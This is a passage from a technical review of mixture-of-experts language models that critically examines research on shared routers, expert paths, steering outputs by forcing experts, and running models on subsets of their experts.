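Layers in a block share a router and tend to choose the same experts, because a token's vector changes only gradually from one layer to the next. The token from the introduction has the vector (1, 2) and router scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. If the layer adds (0.1, −0.2), the next layer receives (1.1, 1.8). The same router now gives scores of 2, 0.9, 0.55 and −0.7, so it chooses experts 1 and 2 again. A bigger change to the vector could still lead to different experts, even with a shared router.

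Gu and colleagues also give an informal argument in terms of probabilities. Suppose a shared router gives expert $k$ the probability $\phi_k$ in both layers, and that this probability varies between tokens. The chance that both layers choose expert $k$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_k^2] > \left(\mathbb{E}[\phi_k]\right)^2,$$

where the right side is the chance if the two choices were unrelated. If $\phi_k$ is 0.9 for half the tokens and 0.1 for the rest, the two sides are 0.41 and 0.25.

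The researchers wrongly treat the choices of separate routers as almost independent. Two routers with unrelated weights can still make choices that predict each other, because both respond to the same token. If commas always go to expert 3 in one layer and expert 11 in the next, the first choice predicts the second. In the researchers' own measurements, the correlation between routing decisions in consecutive layers was 62% even with separate routers, compared with 85.6% with shared ones.

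PathMoE strengthens a pattern that others had already seen in ordinary models. *Exploiting Inter-Layer Expert Affinity for Accelerating Mixture-of-Experts Model Inference* (2024) shows that in a small GPT model with 32 experts per layer, the expert chosen in one layer helps to predict the expert chosen in the next. In *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) studied four released models. They took the part of each token's vector that affects routing and rotated it so that all layers used the same coordinates. A single linear rule could then predict this part from one layer to the next, with 79% to 90% of the explanatory power of separate rules for each pair of layers. Other parts of the vector were even easier to predict, so the full explanation is probably more complicated, but separate routers are clearly far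 from independent.

### Accuracy at 0.9 billion parameters

Gu and colleagues compared several ways of linking the layers' choices, using average accuracy on eight benchmarks and validation perplexity:

| Routing | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Separate routers | 47.53% | 12.91 |
| Router shared by 4 layers | 49.62% | 12.29 |
| Router shared by 8 layers | 48.89% | 12.53 |
| Router shared by all 24 layers | 48.40% | 12.92 |
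| Same choice forced for 8 layers | 47.74% | 13.34 |
| Random routers that never learn | 45.12% | 16.14 |

Sharing a router between four layers gave the best results on both measures. But more agreement between layers is not always better, since forcing eight layers to make the same choice gave a higher perplexity than separate routers did. The best block size also seems to depend on the training text. On a different dataset, DCLM-Pro, sharing one router across all layers scored 50.63%, compared with 50.09% for blocks of eight and 49.79% for separate routers.

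The headline gain of 2.1 points partly reflects another change. Gu and colleagues trained PathMoE without a balancing loss but kept the loss for the ordinary model. An appendix gives all four combinations:

| | With balancing loss | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Separate routers | 47.53% | 47.98% |
| Router shared by 4 layers | 48.14% | 49.62% |

Sharing routers gained 0.6 points when both models used the balancing loss and 1.6 points when neither did. The paper estimates the variation between checkpoints at about 0.28 points, so the larger gain is fairly convincing and the smaller one less so. It does not report how much the results vary between training runs. This comparison also leaves out perplexity, so some of the drop in perplexity from 12.91 to 12.29 may also come from removing the balancing loss.

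PathMoE works without that loss, which is surprising given the risk of router collapse. One possible reason is that four layers share each router vector, so if an expert gets no tokens in one layer, its vector can still get a gradient from the other three. But Gu and colleagues support their claim of balanced expert use with accuracy and training curves, not the experts' loads. Accuracy is poor evidence of balance, since the ordinary model also scored slightly higher without the loss, and small models in an earlier study collapsed in some layers with almost no effect on perplexity.

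*Tying the Loop* (Jaggi, 2026) offers a check on whether agreement between layers improves prediction. Its 32-layer models share experts and attention weights within groups of layers, and Jaggi compared shared and separate routers. In one configuration, sharing the router raised the rate at which two layers had the same top expert from 16% to 73%, but the loss only changed from 3.512 to 3.511. Across all configurations with 32 experts per layer, the loss differed by at most 0.009, and neither kind of router was consistently better. Unlike in PathMoE, the layers in these models share experts, so there is less to coordinate between them. Still, the results show that routing can become much more consistent without improving prediction.

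### Training with only 10, 100 or 500 paths

The experiment closest to a test of pathways restricts which routes tokens can take. Gu and colleagues trained a model with blocks of eight layers for 5,000 steps, just 1.25% of the full run, and listed its most frequent paths. They then continued training with only the top 10, 100 or 500 allowed:

| Paths allowed | Average accuracy | Average without BoolQ |
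|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.22% | 44.32% |
| 100 | 48.18% | 46.95% |
| 500 | 48.86% | 47.35% |
| All | 48.71% | 47.60% |

The model did about as well when limited to 500 paths as it did with no limit. The small lead with 500 paths comes from BoolQ, the yes-or-no benchmark whose scores were also erratic in Case 4. Performance fell clearly with ten paths, perhaps partly because ten paths can include at most ten of a layer's 16 experts as top choices.

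This suggests that most of the variety in paths is unnecessary for these benchmarks. A related model spread 7.18 million tokens over 5.11 million paths, yet 500 were enough for training. The experiment does not establish Gu and colleagues' conclusion that the model naturally concentrates on a moderate number of specialised paths. Almost 99% of training remained when the restriction began, so the experts could adapt to whatever tokens reached them along the allowed paths. A different set of 500 might have worked as well as these frequent ones, but Gu and colleagues did not test a random set.

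A model that passes the training test could easily fail when experts are blocked after training, because it can no longer adapt. If the model fails a task when all experts outside the task's usual path are disabled, that path is not self-sufficient, even if the model could have learned to do without the other experts.

There are two further reasons for caution. A path includes only the top expert in each layer, but the model uses four, and it is unclear how the restriction treated the other three. If the router could choose them freely, a token could take many more than 500 routes. The researchers also report only accuracy here, which can hide large differences in how well models predict text. The model with random, frozen routers scored only 2.4 points lower than the ordinary model on the benchmarks, though its perplexity was 25% higher.

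### Sending tokens to the wrong experts

In another experiment, Gu and colleagues did disturb finished models, by shuffling the experts' numbers within each layer so that the router's choices led to the wrong experts. When they shuffled every layer, perplexity rose by 5,328% in the ordinary model and by 237% in PathMoE.

The PathMoE paper describes its model as both more specialised and more robust. The specialisation claim rests on another entropy, which measures how many different expert numbers a single token uses across the layers. By the last layer, it was 11% lower in PathMoE. But this entropy measures consistency within a token's route, not differences between tokens. If every token used expert 5 in all 24 layers, the entropy would be zero and nothing would be specialised. Sharing a router also lowers this entropy by design.

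The same applies to their measure of agreement between consecutive layers. They first matched up the experts of different layers to make the agreement as high as possible, then calculated the Jaccard similarity of the selected sets. It was about 79% in PathMoE and 48% in the ordinary model. Two sets of four experts have a similarity of 60% if they share three and 33% if they share two. The large gap confirms that sharing routers makes the choice of experts more consistent from layer to layer, but a token can be sent to matching experts even if the model's output doesn't depend on them.

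The shuffling test gives better evidence of whether a model needs its pathways, and it arguably points away from specialisation. No self-contained pathway can survive when every layer sends tokens to the wrong experts. PathMoE's perplexity rose less than the ordinary model's, which suggests that its experts can stand in for one another better, or that it depends less on its experts and more on its other parts. Its experts are not fully interchangeable, since perplexity still more than tripled. The ordinary model, whose routes were less consistent, depended much more on each token reaching the right experts.

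### Sixteen billion parameters

The larger model has 16.2 billion parameters, of which 2.13 billion are active, and 28 layers with 64 experts each and top-6 routing. Gu and colleagues trained one version with separate routers and one with shared routers (PathMoE), both without a balancing loss. PathMoE did better on 10 of 12 benchmarks and averaged 50.34%, compared with 48.39% for the version with separate routers.

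The gains were uneven. CommonsenseQA rose by 5.7 points and ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, by 5.1. HellaSwag, which tests sentence completion, rose by only 0.1, and MMLU by 0.4. TriviaQA and SocialIQA fell by less than a point each. MMLU has four answer options, so scores of around 35% are not far above the 25% expected from guessing. This case is therefore a test of larger models more than of harder tasks.

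Training both models without a balancing loss treats them equally but may put the ordinary model at a disadvantage. Removing the loss did no harm with 16 experts per layer, but with 64, more experts could go unused. The natural baseline would have been a model with separate routers and a well-tuned balancing loss, which is closer to how developers normally train such models. The block size may also have changed. Under the paper's naming rule, "PathMoE" without a number means one router for all layers, though it is also the general name of the method.

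The comparison between methods showed a similar gain in the larger model, which has 18 times as many parameters. The path structure may also have carried over, but the paper reports measurements of path entropy, agreement between layers and linguistic grouping, and tests with restricted paths and shuffled experts, only for the smaller model. The abstract mentions better perplexity at both sizes, but the detailed results for the larger model include only benchmark accuracy.

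Repeating the entropy measurement would not help much. With 64 experts in each of 28 layers, there are about $4 \times 10^{50}$ possible paths, and nearly every token in a sample of a few million might take its own path. Measuring how well the expert in one layer predicts the expert in the next would be more useful. This needs only a 64-by-64 table for each pair of adjacent layers, which a few million tokens can fill.

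The closest evidence on path structure at this size comes from a different method. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, leave the routers separate and add two losses. One rewards strong links between experts in adjacent layers, and the other penalises experts for responding alike to the same token. Fine-tuning two released models of about 16 billion parameters with these losses raised their average scores on eight benchmarks by 3.9 and 4.6 points. Hu and colleagues report that improvements accompanied clearer paths across layers. Since they trained for clearer paths and more distinct experts at once, the gains cannot be credited to the paths alone.

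### Paths fixed before training

An older system imposed paths rather than leaving them to form during training. In *DiPaCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2024) wanted to train a language model on groups of chips that rarely communicate. They divided the network into two levels of 16 modules, which gives 256 paths of 150 million parameters each. Before the main training began, a router assigned every document to a path based on its first 32 tokens. Different groups of chips then trained different paths, and every few hundred steps they averaged the modules those paths shared.

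With one path per sequence, the system reached a perplexity of 12.22, compared with 11.41 for a dense model of 1.3 billion parameters. It had been trained with a single path per document, which made training practical, but choosing a new path every 64 tokens during testing lowered its perplexity to 11.38. Training used much more computation than a good dense model would need for the same perplexity.

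In DiPaCo, increasing the number of paths from 16 to 256 when they shared no modules raised perplexity from 13.9 to 14.2 after 10,000 steps, because each path had too little text to learn from and overfit. Douillard and colleagues saw no such overfitting with 256 paths built from shared modules, where they also let each document train two paths. Ordinary MoE models also share experts between paths, which may be why they train well despite having more possible paths than any dataset could cover.

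## Case 7: whether expert paths carry meaning and change behaviour

In Case 6's model with 0.9 billion parameters, tokens with similar linguistic functions tended to share expert paths. Two studies from 2026 examined whether paths in released models also carry meaning and change behaviour. Tokens that share a path often have related meanings, even across languages. Forcing a token onto a different path can change what the model writes, though it affects the form of the text much more than its topic. Most of the evidence comes from one model with 30 billion parameters.

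### What the router can and cannot read

Ye and colleagues start from the fact that a router computes its scores with a single matrix multiplication, so only certain directions in a token's hidden state affect those scores. If we add a third number, always 0, to each of the four router vectors from the introduction, a token with the vector (1, 2, 5) gets the same scores as before (2, 1, 0.5 and −1). Changing its last number to 500 would not change them. The token's router-visible part is (1, 2, 0) and its router-blind part is (0, 0, 5).

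In a real model, the visible directions don't line up with single numbers in the vector. Ye and colleagues find them with a singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into independent directions. If the rows of $R$ are a layer's router vectors, then

$$R = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad \mathbf{h}^{\text{vis}} = V V^\top \mathbf{h}, \qquad \mathbf{h}^{\text{blind}} = \mathbf{h} - V V^\top \mathbf{h},$$

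where $V$ keeps only the directions with non-zero singular values. Since $R\,\mathbf{h}^{\text{blind}} = 0$, no change to the blind part can alter that layer's choice of experts. The selected experts still receive both parts.

The router uses only a small part of the hidden state. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hidden state has 2,048 dimensions, but each layer has 128 experts, so the router can respond to at most 128 directions. In gpt-oss-20b, the limit is 32 directions out of 2,880.

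Ye and colleagues applied this split to six models with 7 to 106 billion parameters and trained simple classifiers on each part to predict the top expert. The visible part predicted the current layer's expert with about 99% accuracy, which is expected almost by definition. It predicted the next layer's expert with only about 35% accuracy, compared with 65% to 75% for the blind part. They conclude that the control signal "rotates", meaning that the directions that determine routing in one layer matter much less in the next, where routing depends mostly on information that could not affect the previous router.

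The 35% is well above chance, since guessing would be right about 1% to 3% of the time with 32 to 128 experts and fairly even loads. Ye and colleagues therefore understate it when they describe it as almost no information. The result is compatible with Labzin and colleagues' finding in Case 6 that one linear rule largely predicts how the routing part changes between layers. The comparison is also uneven, because the blind part has 15 times as many dimensions as the visible part in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 89 times as many in gpt-oss-20b. A fair test would compare the visible part with the same number of random directions, which Ye and colleagues did not do.

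The same problem affects their finding that a token's language, identity and position are mostly in the blind part, especially in the middle layers. For language, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*. They compared how four models route translations of the same text. Routing for other languages differed most from routing for English in the first and last layers, and least in the middle ones. They measured the routing directly, so the number of visible dimensions doesn't affect the result. The pattern was weakest in OLMoE, which can process few languages other than English.

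### Do tokens on the same path share a meaning?

Ye and colleagues' best-known example is the colon. They collected colons with three functions: type annotations in code (`count: int`), colons that introduce a list, and clock times (09:30). In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three groups took visibly different paths through the 48 layers, though the token was identical. The router must therefore be responding to context, but it may be responding to the kind of text rather than the colon's function, because type annotations occur in code and most of the other colons in prose. One could check this with the colon after `else` in Python, which has a different function from a type annotation but appears in the same kind of text.

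Ye and colleagues then looked for shared paths among ten million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens in gpt-oss-20b, defining a path by a token's top expert in each of layers 8 to 16. One path contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. Another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in all three languages, and a third contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald. They say that thousands of paths are similarly coherent, but they don't report what share of all tokens these paths cover. Many tokens may follow a path that no other token follows, as most did in Case 6, because nine layers allow about 35 trillion paths.

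The tokens on one path may share a meaning that also appears on many other paths. For example, every token on the "overseas" path may concern foreign countries, while other mentions of foreign countries are scattered over hundreds of other paths. A pathway in the sense of Case 1 would require most tokens of one kind to use the same few paths.

In their main quantitative test, Ye and colleagues sorted tokens into 32 clusters per layer instead of using expert paths directly. They did this separately for the visible part, the blind part and the whole hidden state. For each version, they grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters in all nine layers, then drew ten tokens from each of 100 groups. After they removed the few groups that an automated check rated as uninterpretable, the groups based on the visible part contained 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.4 for the whole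 hidden state and 1.1 for the blind part, where a group was nearly always the same token repeated.

The abstract calls the visible clusters "substantially more monosemantic", which is misleading because at least 95% of the groups passed the check in every version. The visible clusters were more varied in wording but no more coherent. Some of that variety could be trivial, since "Exhibition" and "exhibition" can count as different tokens. Compressing any hidden state to 32 dimensions also loses detail, probably including the exact identity of the token. It is still interesting that the groups stayed coherent after losing so much detail.

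The test covers only one model and does not show whether the experts on a path do anything specific to the path's meaning. Tokens with similar hidden states will usually share experts anyway, according to the argument in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. Ye and colleagues describe the effect of their split on the model's behaviour as an open question.

### Forcing a token onto another path

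Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, took up that question by changing the paths and watching the output. Their main model is Qwen3-30B-A3B, which normally uses eight experts per layer. To find a path for clock times, they ran typical examples through the model and recorded the top expert in each layer. The most common top expert in each layer became the target. While the model generated text, they added a constant $s$, usually 8, to the target's score:

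$$\tilde{z}_i = \begin{cases} z_i + s & \text{if expert } i \text{ is the target} \\ z_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The router then chose the other seven experts as usual. Adding 8 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 3,000. A target that would otherwise have 0.8% as much weight as the other seven experts combined therefore gets about 24 times as much as they do, which gives it a gate weight of 0.96.

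Adding such a large constant could disturb the output whichever expert receives it, so Athmaram and colleagues also tested random paths, in which they added the same constant to one randomly chosen expert in each layer.

Their first prompts ended in the colon of a type annotation, after which the model normally writes a type such as "float". When they forced the clock-time path in layers 8 to 39, digits made up 79.2% of the output, compared with 8.7% without steering and 1.8% with a random path. The paper emphasises the 44-fold increase over the random path, but the ninefold increase over the normal model is more informative, because the random path itself lowered the share of digits.

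This is clear evidence that the choice of experts can change what a model writes. But the outputs were strings such as "188108824081", not clock times, so the path seems to promote digits in general.

To test topics, they built a religion path from Chinese words and forced it while the model continued 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the path could not succeed just by making the model repeat the words used to build it. English religion words became 7.1 times as likely as with a random path, and 12.4 times as likely on a second list of words. The effect was larger than with any of 30 random paths, but the generated text hardly changed. The higher likelihoods support Ye and colleagues' claim that paths group tokens by meaning across languages, with evidence from the model's predictions rather than a selection of examples.

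### Why digits reached the text and topics did not

Athmaram and colleagues suggest that formats reinforce themselves, so that once the model has written a digit, another becomes more likely even without steering. When they steered only the first generated token, the share of digits rose from 0.085 to 0.21, and steering the first four raised it to 0.60. They suspect that religion words don't reinforce themselves.

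A simpler explanation is that the push towards religion was too weak to show. Steering raised the combined probability of religion words from 0.12% to 0.83%, so the model would still write one only about every 120 tokens. With the clock-time path, the probability of clock-time tokens reached 46% in one test, which is high enough to show up in the text at once, with or without reinforcement. Topics also probably do reinforce themselves, since a text that mentions a priest is more likely to mention a church. Researchers could check this by turning steering off, inserting one religion word into the text, and measuring whether more follow.

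Six of the nine concepts (medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time) did not even shift the probabilities reliably. Religion and money had strong effects, and law had a weak one that did not extend to its second list of words. Athmaram and colleagues tested whether concepts with rarer or more distinctive words are easier to promote, but neither property predicted the results (correlation of 0.11 for both).

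Religion words may simply be easy to promote. Forcing the nature path multiplied the odds of religion words by about 5 and lowered the odds of nature words, and forcing the law path raised religion words about as much as law words. Forcing the religion path multiplied the odds of religion words by about 13, so that path does seem to carry something specific. But two clear successes out of nine are too few to conclude that paths control topics in general.

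### How much of the effect is the path

The steering strength $s$ mattered as well as the path. With $s = 6$, the target was already the top expert in every steered layer. Raising $s$ to 8 left the path unchanged, as Ye and colleagues define it, but increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457, so the extra effect must come from gate weight.

A top expert in this model normally has a gate weight of about 0.42, but the forced experts had about 0.96. The intervention therefore almost turned a model that combines eight experts into one that uses a single expert. Athmaram and colleagues also tried lower weights, which the model's rescaling raised somewhat. At a nominal 0.42 (0.55 after rescaling), religion words were still 3.45 times as likely as without steering, although the interval was wide (1.44 to 9.82) and the result on the second list was not significant. At a nominal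 0.125, an equal share among eight experts (0.27 after rescaling), the effect disappeared.

Gate weight explains only part of the effect, since random experts with similar activity or similarly large outputs did not raise religion words nearly as much. The choice of experts seems to determine what the model favours, and their gate weight seems to determine how strongly the model favours it.

It is unclear whether the experts have to form a path. Forcing the religion experts in only one block of eight middle layers raised religion words 3.5-fold, and doing so in only the other block raised them 8.4-fold. If these effects multiply, forcing both blocks should give about a 29-fold increase. Forcing the whole middle band gave between 7-fold and 28-fold in different experiments. So there is no sign that the complete path has an effect beyond the combined effects of its parts, and "many experts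 that each favour religion" may describe the result just as well.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, give another reason to think so. They replaced experts in two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, and measured the change in the model's preference between two answers. Replacing an expert can also change which experts later layers select. When the researchers prevented this, the average effect was still 91% as large in one model and 93% as large in the other. An expert seems to influence the answer mostly through its own output, not by changing which experts the token reaches later. But they changed at most three layers at a time, so the route could matter more when an intervention covers half the network.

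None of this shows that the model needs the path in normal use. Athmaram and colleagues removed one naturally selected target expert in one layer and compared this with removing a similar expert outside the path. They found no reliable difference for religion or clock times. The clock-time prompts were a poor test because the model gave the right kind of token a probability of 99.98%. Other experts may also make up for the loss of one. Athmaram and colleagues leave the removal of a whole path to future work.

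Bandarkar and colleagues used a gentler intervention that improved accuracy. They identified middle-layer experts that are especially active on mathematics in English, then raised those experts' scores while the model solved problems in ten other languages. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they raised the scores of 22 experts by half the standard deviation of the layer's scores, and average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.0%. It rose from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE, and from 68.9% to 71.5% in gpt-oss-20b, where they forced the model to use the chosen experts. Extending the intervention slightly beyond the middle layers lowered accuracy. They tuned the settings for each model, which may exaggerate gains this small, but the result suggests that routing also matters under less extreme conditions.

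### Four models, and the failure in DeepSeek-V2-Lite

Athmaram and colleagues repeated the religion experiment in three other models and checked how many of six concepts had a path of their own:

| Model | Total parameters | Routed experts (active) | Shared experts | Concepts with their own path | Religion words, relative to a random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 128 (8) | 0 | 6 of 6 | 7.1× |
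| Qwen1.5-MoE | 14.3 billion | 60 (4) | 4 | 3 of 6 | 3.2× |
| OLMoE | 7 billion | 64 (8) | 0 | 6 of 6 | 1.3× |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7 billion | 64 (6) | 2 | 5 of 6 | 0.2× |

Their results hardly support their claim that steering works better when concepts have separate paths. OLMoE has six separate paths and almost no steering effect, while Qwen1.5-MoE has only three and the second-largest effect.

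Size doesn't explain the pattern either. The largest model responded most strongly, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite is slightly larger than Qwen1.5-MoE and showed no effect. Athmaram and colleagues suspect the cause is its small experts and shared experts, which may leave no routed expert with enough influence over a concept. But Qwen1.5-MoE also has small experts and, according to its developer Qwen, four shared experts, twice as many as DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

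The method may partly explain why forcing paths failed in OLMoE. Qwen3-30B-A3B rescales the gate weights of the selected experts so that they sum to one. OLMoE does not, and its selected experts normally have a combined weight of only about 0.4. Adding 8 to one score unintentionally raised this to 0.98, and forcing the clock-time path did not increase the share of digits in the output. When Athmaram and colleagues kept the combined weight at its normal level, the share rose from 0.04 to 0.28. However, only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time, and religion words still did not become more likely than in the unmodified model.

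DeepSeek-V2-Lite may have the same problem, because the default settings for the DeepSeek-V2 family leave the gate weights unscaled in the software library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Repeating the experiment with the total weight held constant would take little compute and should be done before proposing any theory about shared experts.

Training data could also matter, since both models that responded well come from the same developer. If the religion path for OLMoE also came from Chinese words, a weak result would not be surprising, because OLMoE was trained mainly on English. On this evidence, design, training or measurement is more likely than size to explain why some models responded better, but the four models differ in all of these, so we can't tell which is responsible.

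### Single experts in much smaller models

Ye and colleagues argue that researchers should interpret paths instead of single experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, find that single experts can matter too, though in models with only 76 to 84 million parameters. Each of the eight layers has 1,024 experts, and each expert has just one input direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and one output direction $\mathbf{u}_i$:

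$$\mathrm{Expert}_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{u}_i \, \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

The SiLU function keeps large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps large negative ones to almost zero. The routing is "geometric" because the router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose directions are closest to the token's.

An expert of this kind always adds some multiple of the same vector, so Ternovtsii and Bilak could calculate directly which words it promotes. One expert promotes "before", "after" and "prior", and another promotes "London", "Paris" and "Berlin". A single vector can still promote unrelated words, although Ternovtsii and Bilak call these experts monosemantic by construction. By their own inspection, about 15% of the experts had a single clear category and 65% were moderately polysemantic.

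They then intervened on some of the clear ones. Moving tokens towards an expert for time words raised the probability of such words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts. Blocking a time expert lowered it by 34%, and replacing the output direction of a geographic expert lowered the probability of place names by 46%. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because only a handful of the 1,024 experts are active for any token, so a random one is almost never in use. Blocking a different active expert would be more informative.

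The same researchers report in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* that the routing layout hardly affects how well these models predict text. They compared five layouts, including one that selects 12 experts at once and one that selects four experts three times in a row. Across 15 training runs, perplexity stayed between 33.9 and 34.7. Even a random router that was never trained reached 35.0.

This is compatible with the evidence that particular experts matter, because the comparison of layouts trains a new model each time and the experts can adapt, as they could in Case 6 when training allowed only 500 paths. A finished model is more sensitive to changes in routing. Ternovtsii and Bilak took the model that selects experts three times and made it keep its first choice throughout. Perplexity rose by 7.6%, although the model's later choices were normally almost the same as its first.

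The finding about layouts may not hold in larger models. A dense network with the same computation per token had a perplexity of 34.5, within the range of the five layouts. The experts therefore improved prediction very little, so better routing could add little. In Gu and colleagues' 0.9-billion-parameter model, an untrained random router raised perplexity by 25%, compared with about 3% here.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* also offers some evidence on whether a second training run produces the same experts. For each expert, the researchers took the 20 words it promotes most and found the most similar list among the experts of another run. The best match shared about five words on average. They describe this as 500 times chance, but they seem to compare the best of 1,024 matches with an average random pair. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the best of 1,024 random lists would share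 one word. The overlap is therefore closer to five times chance, which still suggests that some roles recur. The experts' weights, however, were no more alike than random ones.

Ternovtsii and Bilak don't claim that their results extend to models with billions of parameters, where each expert has many input and output directions. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested single experts in models of that size. They disrupted a model's recall of a fact by adding noise to the subject of the sentence, such as "France" in "The capital of France is". They then restored one expert's original output and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer recovered.

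In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring one expert in layer 44 produced about half the recovery of restoring the whole layer, and much more than restoring other active experts. Restoring its output from a different fact did not help, so the effect was specific to the fact. In Mixtral 8×7B, restoring the expert that Lu and colleagues selected produced less recovery than restoring the other active expert, and only restoring both together had an effect specific to the fact.

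A single expert can therefore make a specific contribution in some large models, but not all. Mixtral has more parameters than Qwen3-30B-A3B, so size alone can't explain the difference. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's 128 experts per layer may have narrower roles than Mixtral's eight, but they note that the two models also differ in training data, optimisation and the facts that passed their filters.

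## Case 8: running a large model on a subset of its experts

If a model has self-sufficient pathways, the experts it uses for one domain should still work without the others. This is a stricter test than those in Case 7, where most of the network stayed in place. Two models have at least partly passed it. EMO, a 14-billion-parameter model trained for this purpose, lost about one point on a general exam when it ran on a quarter of its experts, while an ordinary MoE trained on the same data lost more than eleven. DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model with no such training, solved competition mathematics as well with half its experts as with all. But passing does not establish that a model has pathways, because duplicated abilities can also make it robust (see Case 1).

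### One pool of experts per document

The researchers behind *EMO*, from the Allen Institute for AI and Berkeley, start from the observation that all the tokens in a document usually belong to the same domain. During pretraining, they make every token in a document choose its experts from a shared pool. The router computes its usual probability $p_{t,i}$ for each token $t$ and expert $i$. The pool for a document of $T$ tokens then consists of the $d$ experts with the highest average

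$$\bar{p}_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{t,i}$$

Suppose a layer has four experts, the pool size is two, and each token uses one expert. A document has three tokens, with router probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4). The averages are about 0.33, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.20, so experts 1 and 2 form the pool. The third token would normally go to expert 4 but must use expert 2 instead.

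The model gets no domain labels, and different documents can use different pools. The researchers draw the pool size at random for each document, from eight experts up to all of them. When they fixed the size at 32 in a shorter trial, the model scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts but only 33.6% with all 128, so it had adapted to that size.

The researchers trained EMO and an ordinary MoE with the same architecture on a trillion tokens, plus 50 billion more in a final phase. Both models have 128 experts per layer, one of them shared, and use eight per token, or about a billion active parameters. With all its experts available, EMO scored 0.4 points better than the ordinary model on MMLU and 0.8 to 1.9 points worse on the four other sets of benchmarks. The researchers say EMO matches the ordinary model, which is fair, but the pools may slightly reduce its performance.

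### Accuracy with fewer experts

To choose experts for a domain, the researchers ran example questions through the model, averaged the router's probabilities, and kept the highest-ranked experts in each layer. Five examples were enough. They did this separately for 16 subject groups in MMLU, for 13 in the harder exam MMLU-Pro, and for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. These are the accuracies in percent, without any retraining:

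| Experts kept per layer | MMLU: ordinary | MMLU: EMO | MMLU-Pro: ordinary | MMLU-Pro: EMO | GSM8K: ordinary | GSM8K: EMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.4 | 42.8 | 19.3 | 18.5 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 39.4 | 42.5 | 16.8 | 18.2 | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 30.8 | 41.4 | 13.2 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 9.5 | 16.6 | 2.3 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 22.7 | 36.1 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 2.9 | 6.9 |

With 16 experts left, the ordinary model's MMLU score had fallen to the 25% expected from guessing. EMO lost only 2.9 points at that size, though that is about a sixth of its margin over guessing. With eight experts left, the router can no longer select among them, but EMO still did much better than guessing.

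Fine-tuning hides much of this difference. After both models were fine-tuned on GSM8K, the ordinary one scored 22.4% with 32 experts and 29.3% with all of them, so it kept about three quarters of its accuracy, compared with about a sixth without fine-tuning. The remaining experts probably adapted during fine-tuning, as in Case 6, when training allowed only 500 paths.

EMO was trained with small pools of experts, so its training resembles the test, much as expert dropout prepared the small network in Case 1. But EMO did not learn to work with just any small pool. When the researchers kept random experts instead, accuracy quickly fell to chance as the subsets shrank.

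An ordinary model can also acquire some of this ability late in training. An appendix to *EMO* describes taking the ordinary MoE after its trillion tokens and using document pools only in the final phase. With 32 experts, the resulting model scored 38.8% on MMLU, about three quarters of the way from the ordinary model's score to EMO's.

The main limitation is that the models are weak. A score of 12% on grade-school problems leaves little ability for a subset of experts to preserve. The experiment also covers only one model size.

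### Topics instead of prepositions

To see what the experts specialise in, the researchers sorted tokens from 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by their router probabilities. An AI system, Claude Code, then labelled the clusters. The ordinary model's clusters were mostly grammatical, such as prepositions, forms of "to be" and fragments of words. EMO's clusters included health, US politics, and reviews of films and books, though some had no topic, such as the ends of sentences.

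Tokens within a document often fell into the same cluster, as expected, because the pools force them to use similar experts. But the training rule doesn't force two medical documents to share a pool. The researchers checked this on 20 million web documents in 24 topics. In the ordinary model, the average router probabilities for most pairs of topics had a cosine similarity above 0.6, while in EMO the similarity was mostly below 0.4, especially in later layers. This difference probably explains why the ordinary model fails when run on a subset of its experts. A medical question contains prepositions, verbs and numbers, so in that model it needs experts of every grammatical kind.

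### Why frequent use is a poor guide

Removing rarely used experts may be safer in some models than in others, because models differ in how unevenly they use their experts. In *MoE-Sieve*, Manzoni (2026) measured this by running ten datasets through three models. If the load were even, the most-used quarter of a layer's experts would receive 25% of activations. They received 53.0% in OLMoE, 37.4% in Qwen1.5-MoE and 42.6% in DeepSeek-MoE-16B.

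Different tasks favoured different experts. In OLMoE, a layer's top quarter is 16 of 64 experts. The top experts for two programming datasets had a Jaccard similarity of 0.83, which means the datasets shared 14 or 15 of the 16. One of these datasets had a similarity of only 0.13 with Wikipedia text, or about four shared experts, about as many as two random sets would share. This seems to conflict with the "standing committee" in Case 5, where nearly the same experts led in every subject, but those subjects all consisted of multiple-choice questions in the same format.

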